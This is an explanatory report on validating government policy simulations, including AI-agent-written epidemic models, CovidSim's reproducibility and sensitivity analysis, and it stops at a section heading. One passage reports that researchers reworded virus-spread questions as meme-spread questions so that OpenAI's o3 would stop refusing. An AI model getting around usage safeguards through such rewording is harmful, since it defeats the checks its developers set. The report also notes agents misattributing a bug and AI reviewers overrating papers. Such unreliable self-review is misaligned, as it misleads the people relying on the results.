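# Validating AI-generated simulations before governments act on them

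## What policy simulations are and what AI now does in them

A policy simulation is a computer model used to estimate what would happen under one or more government choices. Governments use these models when they cannot test the choices first, as with an epidemic, a tax change or a flood barrier. Validation means testing whether a model represents the world well enough for a stated use. Scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about how much validation can establish. That debate now extends to AI systems, which write some of these models and simulate the people in others.

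### Report 9

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London released one of the best-known policy simulations of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) is generally known as Report 9. It examined what a government with no vaccine could achieve by cutting contact between people, and whether hospitals could cope with the remaining illness. It did not consider the economic and ethical consequences.

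The team adapted an agent-based model originally used to plan for pandemic influenza. This kind of simulation follows many individual actors, whose interactions produce the overall result. The simulated population matches census data on age and household size. Infection passes between people who meet at home, at school or work, or at random in the community, with about a third of transmission in each setting. The parameters, the numbers fed into the model, came largely from early outbreak data. In the model, each case infects 2.4 other people on average at the start, 4.4% of infected people need a hospital bed, and 0.9% die.

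The model by Ferguson and colleagues projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour spontaneously, a case the researchers called unlikely. They compared this case with five main measures: isolating people with symptoms at home, quarantining their households, distancing the over-70s, distancing everybody, and closing schools and universities. For each measure, they guessed how people would behave. For household quarantine, they assumed that half of households would comply, and that people in those households would cut their community contacts by 75% but double their contacts at home.

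The packages fell under two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic without stopping it. Suppression drives case numbers down and keeps them down until a vaccine arrives. For Great Britain, at 2.4 infections per case, the results were these:

| Strategy | Measures | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | None | 510,000 | More than 30 times supply |
| Most effective mitigation | Isolation, household quarantine, distancing of over-70s, for three to four months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times surge capacity |
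| Fullest suppression | Isolation and household quarantine throughout; distancing of everybody and closures switched on and off over two years | 8,700 to 39,000, depending on how early the measures start | 1,200 to 4,900 beds, against roughly 5,000 available |

One reason to run a simulation is that some of its results can be hard to guess from its inputs. Adding school and university closures to the best mitigation package made it less effective at saving lives, shrinking the reduction in deaths from 49% to 29% in one set of runs. Measures that hold infection down for only three months leave few people immune, so a second wave can follow when the measures end.

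Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy at the time. The paper's own effect on the British government is less clear than its fame suggests. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, written for the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, described the paper's aim as mainly pedagogical and felt that its call for suppression reflected a decision the government had essentially made the day before. But government advisers had been looking at runs of the same model since the start of March, so the model probably had much of its influence before the paper was published. Critics have disputed the 510,000 figure ever since, although the scenario it describes never happened.

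### A small epidemic model

A much simpler model shows where a figure like that comes from. Divide a population of $N$ people into those who can still catch the disease ($S$, susceptible), those who have it and can pass it on ($I$, infected), and those who have had it and are immune ($R$, recovered). Three equations give the daily change in each group:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

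Here $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible, and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Multiply the two and the result is the basic reproduction number, $R_0 = \beta D$, the average number of people whom one case infects in a population with no immunity. As people recover, the number falls to $R_t = R_0 S/N$. The middle equation can be rewritten as $\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}(R_t - 1)$, so infections rise while $R_t$ is above 1 and fall once it drops below. (The $R$ that counts recovered people is a different quantity, an unlucky habit of notation in this field.)

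*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) uses a close relative of this model, adding a group for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. Its simulated city has a million inhabitants, $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$. In the three-group version, those values give an $R_0$ of 2. Infections at first grow by about 10% a day, doubling every week. Growth stops when half the city has caught the disease, but people still infected keep spreading it, and the total reaches about 80%. The model represents a policy as a cut in $\beta$. Halving contacts from the start lowers $R_0$ to 1, so the epidemic cannot grow. In general, a government must block a share $1 - 1/R_0$ of transmission to prevent growth, or 58% for the $R_0$ of 2.4 in Report 9.

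The share of people who ever catch the disease, $z$, solves $z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$. For $R_0 = 2.4$ that gives 88%. Report 9's more detailed model gave 81%, presumably in part because people in households and schools keep meeting the same contacts, some of whom are already infected. If 81% of the roughly 65 million people in Great Britain are infected and 0.9% of those die, there are about 475,000 deaths, which is within a tenth of the headline figure. Ferguson reports that the team later obtained almost identical results for the UK from a simpler model that only counts people in groups. The headline figure therefore depended on a few numbers, but the model needed the extra detail about households to represent measures such as household quarantine.

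### Checking, fitting, testing

Verification and calibration are separate activities, though newspapers tend to confuse them. Verification is checking that the program correctly implements its model. For the small model, this could mean running the code with $R_0 = 2$ and checking that the total comes to 80%, as the formula requires. According to Ferguson, formally proving that the code is correct is rarely feasible for any but the simplest epidemic models, so modellers test simplified cases like this one instead. Calibration is adjusting parameters until the model's output fits known data. Report 9 adjusted the rate at which new infections entered the country until the model reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March.

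Validation requires a reason to trust the model on the question at hand, beyond correct code and calibration. A program can implement a bad model flawlessly, and a calibrated model will fit, at least roughly, the data used to calibrate it.

The grounds for trusting a model's output depend on the kind of statement it makes. A forecast states what is expected to happen, so a forecast of next week's hospital admissions can be checked a week later. A projection states what would happen if certain conditions held. A counterfactual states what would have happened under a choice that was not made. The figure of 510,000 deaths was a projection on 16 March 2020. Once the country had changed its behaviour, it became a counterfactual, and no later death count could directly confirm or refute it.

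People use "prediction" and "projection" loosely, and this has done harm. Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues, used "predict" throughout for what were projections. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a UK government review of the pandemic, uses "projection" only for extrapolations a few weeks ahead. It calls the longer what-if runs "scenarios" and says people often mistake them for predictions. This report calls both projections.

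### Can anyone validate a model of the world?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They used "verify" to mean establishing truth, whereas modellers usually mean checking code. Proof is possible in a closed system, such as formal logic, where every component is given, but an aquifer or a climate is an open system. Some of its inputs are unknown or poorly measured, and influences from outside the model's boundary keep affecting it. If the model matches the data, the match may come from two errors that cancel, or a different model might match just as well. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is therefore a logical fallacy, although agreement with observations can support the model to some degree.

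Suppose the small model is fitted to a city where infections are growing by 10% a day. Both $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ fit, and they produce the same growth curve in the early weeks. But the first pair implies that $R_0 = 2$ and that 80% of people eventually catch the disease, while the second implies that $R_0 = 1.5$ and that 58% do. Calibrating to the early growth rate cannot show which pair is right. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious could, but it would not test other assumptions, such as that recovered people stay immune.

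The usual reply is that a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than by whether it is true. The philosopher Wendy Parker defends this view in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020). The two versions of the city's epidemic give different final tolls, but both predict that infections will double within a week if nothing changes, so a hospital manager who needs only that forecast can use either. Report 9 was also more reliable for some purposes than for others. By Ferguson's reckoning, its conclusion that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals would have held even if the death rate had been a third of the one assumed. The model was weaker on timing, since the British epidemic was substantially further along than the team had supposed. Ferguson is judging his own work here, but the arithmetic behind the death-rate claim is easy to check.

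Parker's view narrows the claim made for a model to one that evidence can bear on, but it does not refute Oreskes and her co-authors. Whether a model is adequate for next month's decision is still a claim about an open system, so the evidence for it will also be incomplete. Parker's view also requires someone to state the model's purpose, and how much error that purpose can tolerate, before the results come in. Otherwise, if the model fails at one job, people can always say it was meant for another.

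### Two places for AI

AI is used in policy simulation in two quite different ways. In the first, an AI agent does the modeller's work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in steps by using software tools. The result is an AI-written model, a conventional model with equations and parameters that a person can inspect, but whose code, settings or runs came from the agent. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote and improved its own forecasting programs for influenza, COVID-19 and another respiratory virus during the 2025–26 American season. More modest help is probably more common. For example, a team at the University of Utah used AI-assisted coding to build measles models quickly for public health agencies.

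At the other point, a large language model generates the answers or actions of a set of simulated people, called a language-model population. The attraction of such a population is that it could fill an old gap in how simulations represent behaviour. Report 9 left out spontaneous changes in behaviour because, Ferguson says, nobody had a validated quantitative model of them. Modellers who include behaviour normally write a rule for it. In one version of Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's city, public caution multiplies transmission by $1/(1 + kC)$, where $C$ is the previous day's reported cases and $k$ is 0.0005, so 2,000 cases a day halve transmission. The rule is crude, but anybody can read it and object to it. A language model would instead generate what each resident does on hearing the news.

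Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan had a language model play a different role, the mayor, who sets business restrictions every week in an otherwise conventional epidemic simulation. The text of the mayor's instructions affected the results as a parameter would. In the version without public caution, adding one paragraph about how infections lead to more infections cut the year's cases by roughly a third. Averaging the decisions of ten mayors raised cases by about a third when their instructions lacked the paragraph and halved them when the instructions included it.

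Most of what can go wrong with AI in either position predates language models. An AI-written model can have wrong parameters, missing mechanisms, thin data or coding mistakes, or be used on a question it does not suit, just as a human-written one can. The difference is that a research team can usually explain why it wrote a given line, but if an agent has tried many programs and kept the best scorers, there may be nobody who can. A program may also have scored well by fitting some quirk of the test. Independent review of epidemic code was uncommon even when people wrote all of it, as Ferguson notes, and producing code faster will not add reviewers.

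Simulated populations that run on language models raise problems with less precedent. The rules governing their behaviour are encoded in the model's internal numbers, which officials cannot read. The model's training text may also describe the event that it must reproduce in a test. This is a form of data leakage, the use in a test of information that would not have been available when the forecast was due, and it is hard to rule out when the training text covers much of the internet. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) also warn of stereotyping and of output that is easy to read but hard to explain causally. Evidence on accuracy is mixed at best. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports a study in which "digital twins" did not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they copied.

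### What governments do in 2026

Singapore has published the most detailed description of such a tool. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, dated 11 September 2026, describes an app called Echo. An official pastes in a draft announcement, and AI personas built from transcripts of real focus groups respond as different kinds of Singaporeans might. In a trial, the team used a sample Budget announcement of a $2 billion top-up over three years to a scheme that co-funds pay rises for lower-wage workers. A small-business owner persona raised objections about cost, regulation and manpower. Another persona, the "critical intellectual", asked what would change structurally once the co-funding ended.

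Echo tests messages and doesn't estimate what the wage scheme would do to wages, so it is a borderline case of policy simulation. GovTech Singapore calls its output "hypotheses, not conclusions" and recommends using it to prepare for focus groups with real people. The official examples of models that predict the effects of economic measures are conventional. The UK government publishes a list of models that its health department relies on, including one that predicts how spending would change if part of the tariff for National Health Service prescriptions were revised.

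American health agencies have plans for AI and a working modelling centre, but the documents describing them give limited evidence of how AI is used. The *AI Strategy* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030. FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* reports that the strategy encourages the use of AI agents, which is a statement of intent. The CDC also runs a forecasting centre that produces disease forecasts, simulators and a yearly outlook for the respiratory season for decision-makers. The federal health department's inventory entry, *Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics Disease Modeling*, lists the centre's disease modelling as a use of AI and says that officials can use the results, but it does not mention a decision that they changed.

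Only conventional models have had a documented effect on a national decision. The UK government credits them with shaping the "roadmap" out of lockdown in spring 2021. In the simulations, the outcome depended on how well vaccines would work and how people would behave once restrictions eased, neither of which anyone could yet know. This led to the recommendation to lift each restriction when the data allowed rather than on a fixed date.

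The nearest equivalent for a language-model population is a university's use of one in emergency planning. Between May 2024 and August 2025, Li and colleagues worked with a campus emergency team on a simulation of the university's graduation ceremony, which grew to 13,000 language-model agents moving through the crowd and passing on information. The simulation shaped volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning. The researchers knew of no other case in which policymakers had used such a system in practice. The campus team did not trust the simulation at first, and engaged seriously only when they could check the parts they cared about against reality. Li and colleagues therefore advise others to begin with scenarios whose outcome somebody can verify.

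## Checking the code and the data

Verification is the most mechanical part of testing a policy simulation. Modellers use several methods, each of which finds different faults. The small epidemic model described earlier (a city of a million people, $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$) is simple enough to check with all of them.

### Five tests on a small model

The 80% total is one known answer to test the program against, and the peak is another. If the epidemic starts from a handful of cases, the largest share of the city infected at one time is $1 - (1 + \ln R_0)/R_0$. For $R_0 = 2$ that is 15.3%, so the program should show about 153,000 people infected at the peak. A program that moves forward one day at a time will differ slightly from this figure, because the equations describe continuous change. Halving the time step should roughly halve the difference, and if it doesn't, the program has some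 other error.

A conservation check tests whether the simulation creates or loses people. The right-hand sides of the three equations add up to zero, so $S + I + R$ must equal one million on every day of the run. No group may fall below zero either. Suppose a program subtracts the day's new infections from $S$, then recalculates them from the reduced $S$ before adding them to $I$. It would add fewer people to $I$ than it removed from $S$, and the check would catch the falling total. But the check can miss errors that leave the total unchanged. A program that sent recovered people back to $S$ instead of $R$ would pass, even though it would let people catch the disease repeatedly.

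Sometimes nobody knows the right output, but it is still clear how the output must change when an input changes. Software engineers call a test that checks for this change a metamorphic test. In the city model, halving $\beta$ and doubling $D$ leaves $R_0$ at 2, so the same 80% should catch the disease, but the peak should come twice as late. These tests are especially useful for large agent-based models, which can rarely be solved on paper.

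In an independent re-implementation, a second programmer writes the model from its description without looking at the first program, and the two programmers compare daily counts. This exposes gaps in the description. If it gives only an average infectious period of ten days, one programmer may let a tenth of the infected recover each day, as the equations do, while the other has everybody recover on day ten. Both programs end with 80% of people having been infected, but early infections grow by about 10% a day in the first and about 17% in the second.

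Finally, someone outside the project can re-run the simulation from a frozen copy, which must include the program, its inputs and the exact versions of the other software it uses. If the model involves chance, the copy must also include the seed, the number from which the computer generates its sequence of random numbers. Running the frozen copy of the city model should give exactly the published count for day 60. A match would show where the published number came from, but a program with errors can also pass this test.

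### The dispute over CovidSim

CovidSim is the public version of the program behind Report 9. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) notes that the Imperial team did not release the original code. The team rebuilt the program with help from Microsoft, the code-hosting company GitHub and a Royal Society modelling initiative, and published the result. Most people who attacked or defended the code in 2020 were therefore looking at a cleaned-up version rather than the original.

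Software engineers called the code of one coronavirus simulation "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). Messy code can still give correct results. A review on the website Lockdown Sceptics made the more serious claim that the program gave critically different results from identical seeds and settings. If so, nobody could have checked any figure by running the program again.

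The main example came from a team at the University of Edinburgh, whose note to the developers is quoted in a newspaper report copied into the forum thread *Corona virus* (2020). The team ran the program twice, and the runs differed only in that the second loaded a network file saved by the first. The results were "quite different", and critics put the gap at about 80,000 deaths after 80 days. The developers replied that the model involves chance and that users should average many runs, which was true but did not explain the discrepancy. Holsti (2020), writing in a programmers' newsgroup, explained that the option to load a saved file changed how the program drew its random numbers, so the two runs followed different random sequences. This was a bug, and the developers supplied a fix, but each mode was repeatable on its own.

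Much of the gap of 80,000 deaths may have come from different random numbers shifting the timing of the epidemic, with little effect on the final toll. Rice and colleagues found that runs with different random numbers varied by around 5% in total deaths and by around five days in the timing of the peak. In an epidemic that kills several hundred thousand people within a few months, a five-day shift moves tens of thousands of deaths from one side of a given date to the other.

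Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, carried out the independent check. He had co-founded Codecheck, whose volunteers run the programs behind scientific papers, and CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that Eglen and Ferguson got identical output from the released code, and that most of the differences from the figures printed in Report 9 were under 5%. The certificate gives three reasons for the differences: the program was now deterministic, it used slightly different population files, and the new figures averaged ten runs, whereas Report 9 had used one. Using a single run is a fair criticism of Report 9, although a 5% error would not have changed its conclusions.

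Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, had access to the original closed program. They reproduced Report 9's results exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud service but could not get the same results on an ordinary Linux machine, so reproducing the published numbers depended on the computing environment. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, describes an easier re-run of a different Imperial model of the pandemic. The modellers supplied a Dockerfile, a recipe from which another computer can rebuild the same software environment, and the re-run took several hours of computing but was otherwise straightforward.

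Most of the faults people found in CovidSim could not have affected Report 9. John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer who helped clean up the code, said the bugs were generally in parts of the program that were switched off or never reached. The most relevant error was outside the code, in a settings file. Report 9 described one package of measures as closing both schools and universities, along with isolation, household quarantine and distancing of the over-70s. Rice and colleagues found that the settings file for this package, the one in which closures increased deaths, left out the universities. The result held in their replication, but the printed figure probably describes a country with its schools shut and its universities open. Re-running a frozen copy would never reveal the error, because the copy contains the same settings file, so someone had to compare the file with the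 report's text.

None of these checks tested the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge made clear in its account of Eglen's work. Rice and colleagues found that the model matched recorded deaths better with an $R_0$ of 3 to 3.5 than with the 2.4 used in Report 9. Even a program without bugs would have matched the deaths less well with the lower value.

### How many models can anyone re-run?

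CovidSim received far more scrutiny than most models, and it did unusually well. Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, tried to reproduce the results of 100 randomly chosen modelling papers released between January 2020 and August 2022, and of the 100 most cited from the same period. Seven papers were in both groups. For each paper, the team set up two clean virtual computers, one running Windows and one Linux, followed any instructions the paper supplied, and corrected trivial faults such as wrong file paths. The team set no time limit, and some programs ran for weeks.

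| | Random 100 | Most cited 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a working link to code | 19 | 48 |
| All results reproduced | 4 | 11 |
| Some results reproduced | 8 | 22 |

The main obstacle was missing code. Of the 88 randomly chosen papers from which Henderson and colleagues reproduced nothing, 81 had no working link to code. The available code was often incomplete. Some omitted private scripts or produced only some of the figures, and some only demonstrated the method. Programs very rarely ran to the end and gave results that differed from the published ones. Even in journals that required a statement about code availability, only 18 of 34 papers gave a working link.

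These numbers show how few published results outsiders could check, not how many were wrong. Henderson and colleagues say that reproducing a result is not a meaningful sign of validity on its own. But outsiders cannot look for mistakes in code they cannot get, and in early 2020 governments were acting on such models within days.

### One country's data

A program can be correct, public and easy to re-run and still give a bad answer because of its data. In April 2024, *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They estimated how past changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth in regions around the world. From this, they projected that average incomes by mid-century would be 19% lower than without climate change, with a likely range of 11% to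 29%, almost regardless of future emissions.

In August 2025, the economists Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed in the same journal that removing Uzbekistan, which has well under 1% of the world's output, cut the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. The country's regional economic figures for 1995 to 1999 contained errors. Critics also argued that the paper had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are, which made its range too narrow. Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and changed the method, and their mid-century range widened to between 6% and 31%. They judged the changes too substantial for a correction and withdrew the paper in December 2025.

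The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the estimate into the climate scenarios it released in November 2024, nine months before the criticism appeared. Banks and supervisors use these scenarios to test how financial institutions would cope with climate change.

Re-running the original program on the original data would have reproduced the 19% without exposing the problem. The test that did expose it, leaving out one country at a time to see whether the result changes, is hardly more difficult. A modeller could do the same for the small city by dropping one week of case counts at a time and recalibrating. When a single small country changes a global result this much, either its data are wrong or the method gives it too much influence, and both are worth knowing before a central bank uses the number. An AI agent could run such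 a test in minutes, but it could build a new model on the same faulty figures just as quickly.

### Agents that check their own work

Developers of AI modelling agents have built several of these tests into their systems. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiAgent, which turns a written scenario into an epidemic model. Before writing code, EpiAgent draws a flow graph, a diagram of the groups in the model and the permitted moves between them. For the small model, the graph would be $S \rightarrow I \rightarrow R$. Fixed rules reject impossible moves, such as susceptible people dying of a disease they have not caught. Language models then check the graph against the scenario. If immunity fades in the scenario, for example, the graph needs a path from $R$ back to $S$.

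Once the code exists, EpiAgent checks that it matches the graph, that no group's size becomes negative, and that the total population stays constant apart from deaths. Datta and colleagues found that without these checks, calibration sometimes closely matched the data while producing a negative number of infected people or cumulative deaths that fell over time. EpiAgent treats a negative number as evidence that the model's structure is wrong, and revises the model rather than replacing the number with zero.

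When the researchers switched off the graph check, wrong graphs led to wrong projections in over 87% of cases. The other cases are arguably more worrying, because some of those wrong graphs gave plausible curves when the adjustable parameters compensated for the missing mechanism. Nobody looking at those curves would have noticed the mistake, but it would matter as soon as a government asked about a policy that acts through that mechanism.

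The finished system also passed a kind of metamorphic test. Across six COVID-19 scenarios, projected infections fell as vaccination became broader and rose when the virus was better at evading immunity, as expected. But these are worked cases, and they don't show how often the system would succeed over many attempts. The checking agents are language models from the same company as the ones that write the code, so they may share blind spots.

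*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Kansas State University in which teams of agents search the literature, build a model of a disease spreading through a network of contacts, run it, analyse the output and write a paper. Each lead agent plans its work, carries it out and then reviews the result for errors. A separate agent inspects the graphs, and the software rejects any output with required fields missing. The researchers gave the system five questions, 20 times each, and it produced a complete paper in all 100 runs. Human experts judged that the conclusion was correct, and supported by the simulations, in 79% of the runs. The success rate was about 90% on the two easier questions and 65% on one that needed a kind of simulation the supplied tools could not perform. A single agent with the same tools finished about 80% of its papers but succeeded in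 only 22% to 26% of its attempts.

A finished paper is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct, and a review by another AI adds only limited assurance. A language model gave EpidemIQs' papers about 9 out of 10 and the single agents' papers about 8. Human reviewers, who could open the code and output, gave EpidemIQs about 8 and the single agents between 5 and 6. The language model read only the manuscript.

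One failure shows the limits of self-checking. In one run, an agent wrote its own simulation program and updated people's states in the wrong order, so the first infected people recovered before they could infect anybody and the simulated outbreak was too small. A conservation check would have passed because the number of people had not changed. The analysing agent ran a known-answer test, comparing the result with a mathematical prediction, and noticed a large discrepancy. But it attributed the discrepancy to the changing pattern of contacts, which was the effect under study, and did not find the mistake. People do this too, but someone with no stake in the explanation might have rechecked the code.

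Both systems ran on OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025, so an agent built today would probably make fewer mistakes. Samaei and colleagues attribute about 60% of their failures to faulty logic or method and 30% to convenient but wrong assumptions, and a program with such errors can still run smoothly.

### Letting the agent configure the model instead of coding it

An alternative is to let the agent write as little code as possible. Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026), in *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, present the Epydemix Agent Framework, a layer on top of an existing open-source library of epidemic models called Epydemix. The agent works in four steps:

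1. It looks up the available models and parameters in a register that gives each parameter's meaning, units and permitted range.
2. It describes the scenario in a short configuration file, of about 20 lines. To compare policies, it writes one base file and a few small files that list only what changes. The framework checks each file against the register, and the agent is told to run nothing until the file passes.
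3. The framework runs the scenario through the library's own tested code.
4. The agent asks for summaries, such as the date of the peak, from a saved output bundle.

The bundle is a frozen copy of one run, containing the configuration file, the full simulated results, the parameter values, the library version and a record of any earlier runs it builds on. Anyone can open the configuration file and see, for example, that vaccine effectiveness is set to 85%, without reading any code.

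Validating the file, in the software engineer's sense, catches a negative recovery rate or a misspelt parameter, but not a value that is permitted but wrong. If the small city's $\beta$ should be 0.2 and the agent enters 0.3, the file still passes. The framework also does not remove the need for custom code altogether. In the paper's main example, a comparison of vaccination strategies in Italy, the built-in measure of how many people catch the disease did not work for the type of vaccine in the model. The framework's instructions warned about this, and the agent planned to write a short script instead. An agent without the warning might have reported the wrong figure.

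Gozzi and colleagues compared the framework with freer coding by giving five tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 5. The agent did each task five times with the framework and five times without it, for 50 sessions in all. In the sessions without the framework, it still had the Epydemix library, its documentation and worked examples. The table gives the median with the framework divided by the median without it, so numbers below 1 mean the framework did better.

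| Task | Running time | Text generated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare three scenarios | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Calibrate a model | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Calibrate, then project | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Find the best time to close schools | 2.04 | 1.32 | 1.81 |
| Vary measles vaccination coverage | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The school-closure task is the most informative about verification. The agent had to simulate a three-week closure at 18 starting dates. With the framework, the agent ran each date separately and saved its configuration, seed and results, which is why using the framework cost more. Anybody could later re-run a single date and get the same simulated epidemics. Without the framework, the agent wrote one loop that covered all 18 dates. It organised the results differently in each of the five sessions and kept the full simulated epidemics in only three. An auditor would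 have had to work out each session's format, and in two sessions could not have examined the individual runs without repeating them.

The comparison measured time, text and money, but not whether the answers were right. Gozzi and colleagues call for a shared set of modelling tasks to measure correctness. Their eight additional sessions on the Italian example, half with the framework and half without, give some indication of consistency. With no vaccination, peak hospital occupancy was between about 94,800 and 99,100 beds in all eight. With rapid vaccination, it ranged from about 1,100 to 45,200 beds even among the four sessions that used the framework, mainly because the instructions did not define "rapid" and one session used a much slower rate than the others. The bundle does record the rate used in each session.

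### When the language model is gone

All of this assumes that the frozen copy can include everything the simulation needs. It cannot include a closed language model, which runs only on its owner's computers. If the owner updates the model, the same question may get a different answer, and if the owner retires it, users can no longer query it.

Samaei and colleagues recorded the exact model versions they used, such as the GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025. This is good practice because an undated name may later refer to a newer model, even if the user's program has not changed. But a dated name is useful only while the company still offers that version. A change in the company's usage policy could also make a study easier or harder to repeat, even with the same model. When the researchers tried OpenAI's o3 model as a single agent, it completed fewer than 30% of its runs until they rewrote questions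 about spreading viruses as questions about spreading memes to avoid breaching OpenAI's policy.

An AI-written model can still be used if the agent that wrote it becomes unavailable. The finished program is ordinary code, and an Epydemix configuration file runs without any agent. However, reviewers can no longer repeat the process that produced them, for instance to find out whether the same agent would have built the same model twice.

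A language-model population is more fragile, because the language model is part of the simulation. The same applies to the simulated mayor in Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's city. Researchers who saved the mayor's weekly decisions could replay that year exactly. But if the language model had since been retired, they could not add a paragraph to the mayor's instructions and see what the same mayor would have done. That experiment was the most revealing part of the study. They could repeat it with a newer model, but then a different result might come from the paragraph or from the model.

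Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce the problem. A government can store the model and the software needed to run it with the rest of the frozen copy. Gozzi and colleagues leave it to future tests to determine whether such models could operate the Epydemix framework as well as closed ones.

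## Measuring how much the answer depends on assumptions

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or design choices change. A simple form is to leave out one country at a time, as in the test that exposed the faulty figures for Uzbekistan. Sensitivity analysis is most useful for checking the guesses in a model, because only some of them affect the answer much.

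Suppose one infected person arrives in a large country and the infection spreads unchecked for 60 days. If cases double every five days, they double 12 times, which gives $2^{12}$ or 4,096 cases. If they double every three days, they double 20 times, which gives $2^{20}$ or about a million. An error of two days in the doubling time, which is easy to make early in an outbreak, changes the answer 256-fold.

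### Changing inputs one at a time or together

Now suppose nobody knows whether one infected person arrived or ten. There are four possible answers:

| | Doubling every five days | Doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|
| One imported case | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |
| Ten imported cases | 40,960 | 10,485,760 |

The most familiar kind of sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, returning each to its baseline before changing the next. Starting from the top left, nine extra imported cases add about 37,000 cases by day 60, and faster doubling adds about a million. Both changes together add 10.5 million, compared with about 1.1 million if the separate effects are summed. The inputs interact, because an extra imported case leads to far more cases when the infection spreads quickly.

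Modellers like to change one input at a time because the cause of each change in the output is obvious. This works well if the model is linear, meaning that an input has the same effect wherever the others are set, but for other models it leaves most of the possibilities untested. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric argument. If the possible combinations of three inputs form a cube, moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, and every point it does reach lies within a ball that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills about 0.25% of the space.

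Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. About a third changed one input at a time, although at least 61% of the models were nonlinear and only 7% were clearly linear. A global analysis instead varies all the inputs together. The modeller draws a value for each input from its plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. This usually reveals coding errors too, because it tests combinations of inputs that nobody had tried.

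### Sobol indices

The spread of results from a global analysis shows how uncertain the output is. Sobol indices divide that spread, measured as variance, among the inputs. For an output $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the first-order index $S_i$ and the total index $S_{Ti}$ are

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid X_{\sim i}]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

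where $X_{\sim i}$ means all the inputs except $X_i$. To find the first-order index, fix the input at one value, average the output over everything else, do the same for its other values, and see how much the averages vary. If the four answers in the table are equally likely, the average is about 23,000 cases with slow doubling and 5.8 million with fast doubling. That difference accounts for 43% of the variance. The number of imported cases accounts for 29%, and the remaining 28% comes from the interaction between the two.

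An input's total index is its own share plus the shares of all the interactions it takes part in. The total index is 71% for the doubling time and 57% for the imported cases. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between the two.

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value, so it shows which inputs are most worth measuring. If an input's total index is close to zero, the modeller can safely fix that input anywhere in its range. A low first-order index doesn't justify this, since the input may act mainly through interactions with other inputs.

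Both indices depend on the input ranges that the modeller chose. If a study established that cases double every three days, the doubling time would no longer vary in the analysis, and the imported cases would account for all the remaining variance. Modellers can also be tempted to choose narrow ranges, because an honest analysis may show that a policy could bring large losses as easily as large gains, and clients seldom want that result. Saltelli and colleagues therefore want reviewers to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges.

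Varying inputs independently can also exaggerate the uncertainty when the inputs depend on each other. In the small city model, infections grew by 10% a day both with $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 5$. An analysis that varied $\beta$ and $D$ independently would include two combinations that the case counts have already ruled out: $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$, which means growth of 20% a day, and $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 5$, which means no growth.

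### The 940 inputs of CovidSim

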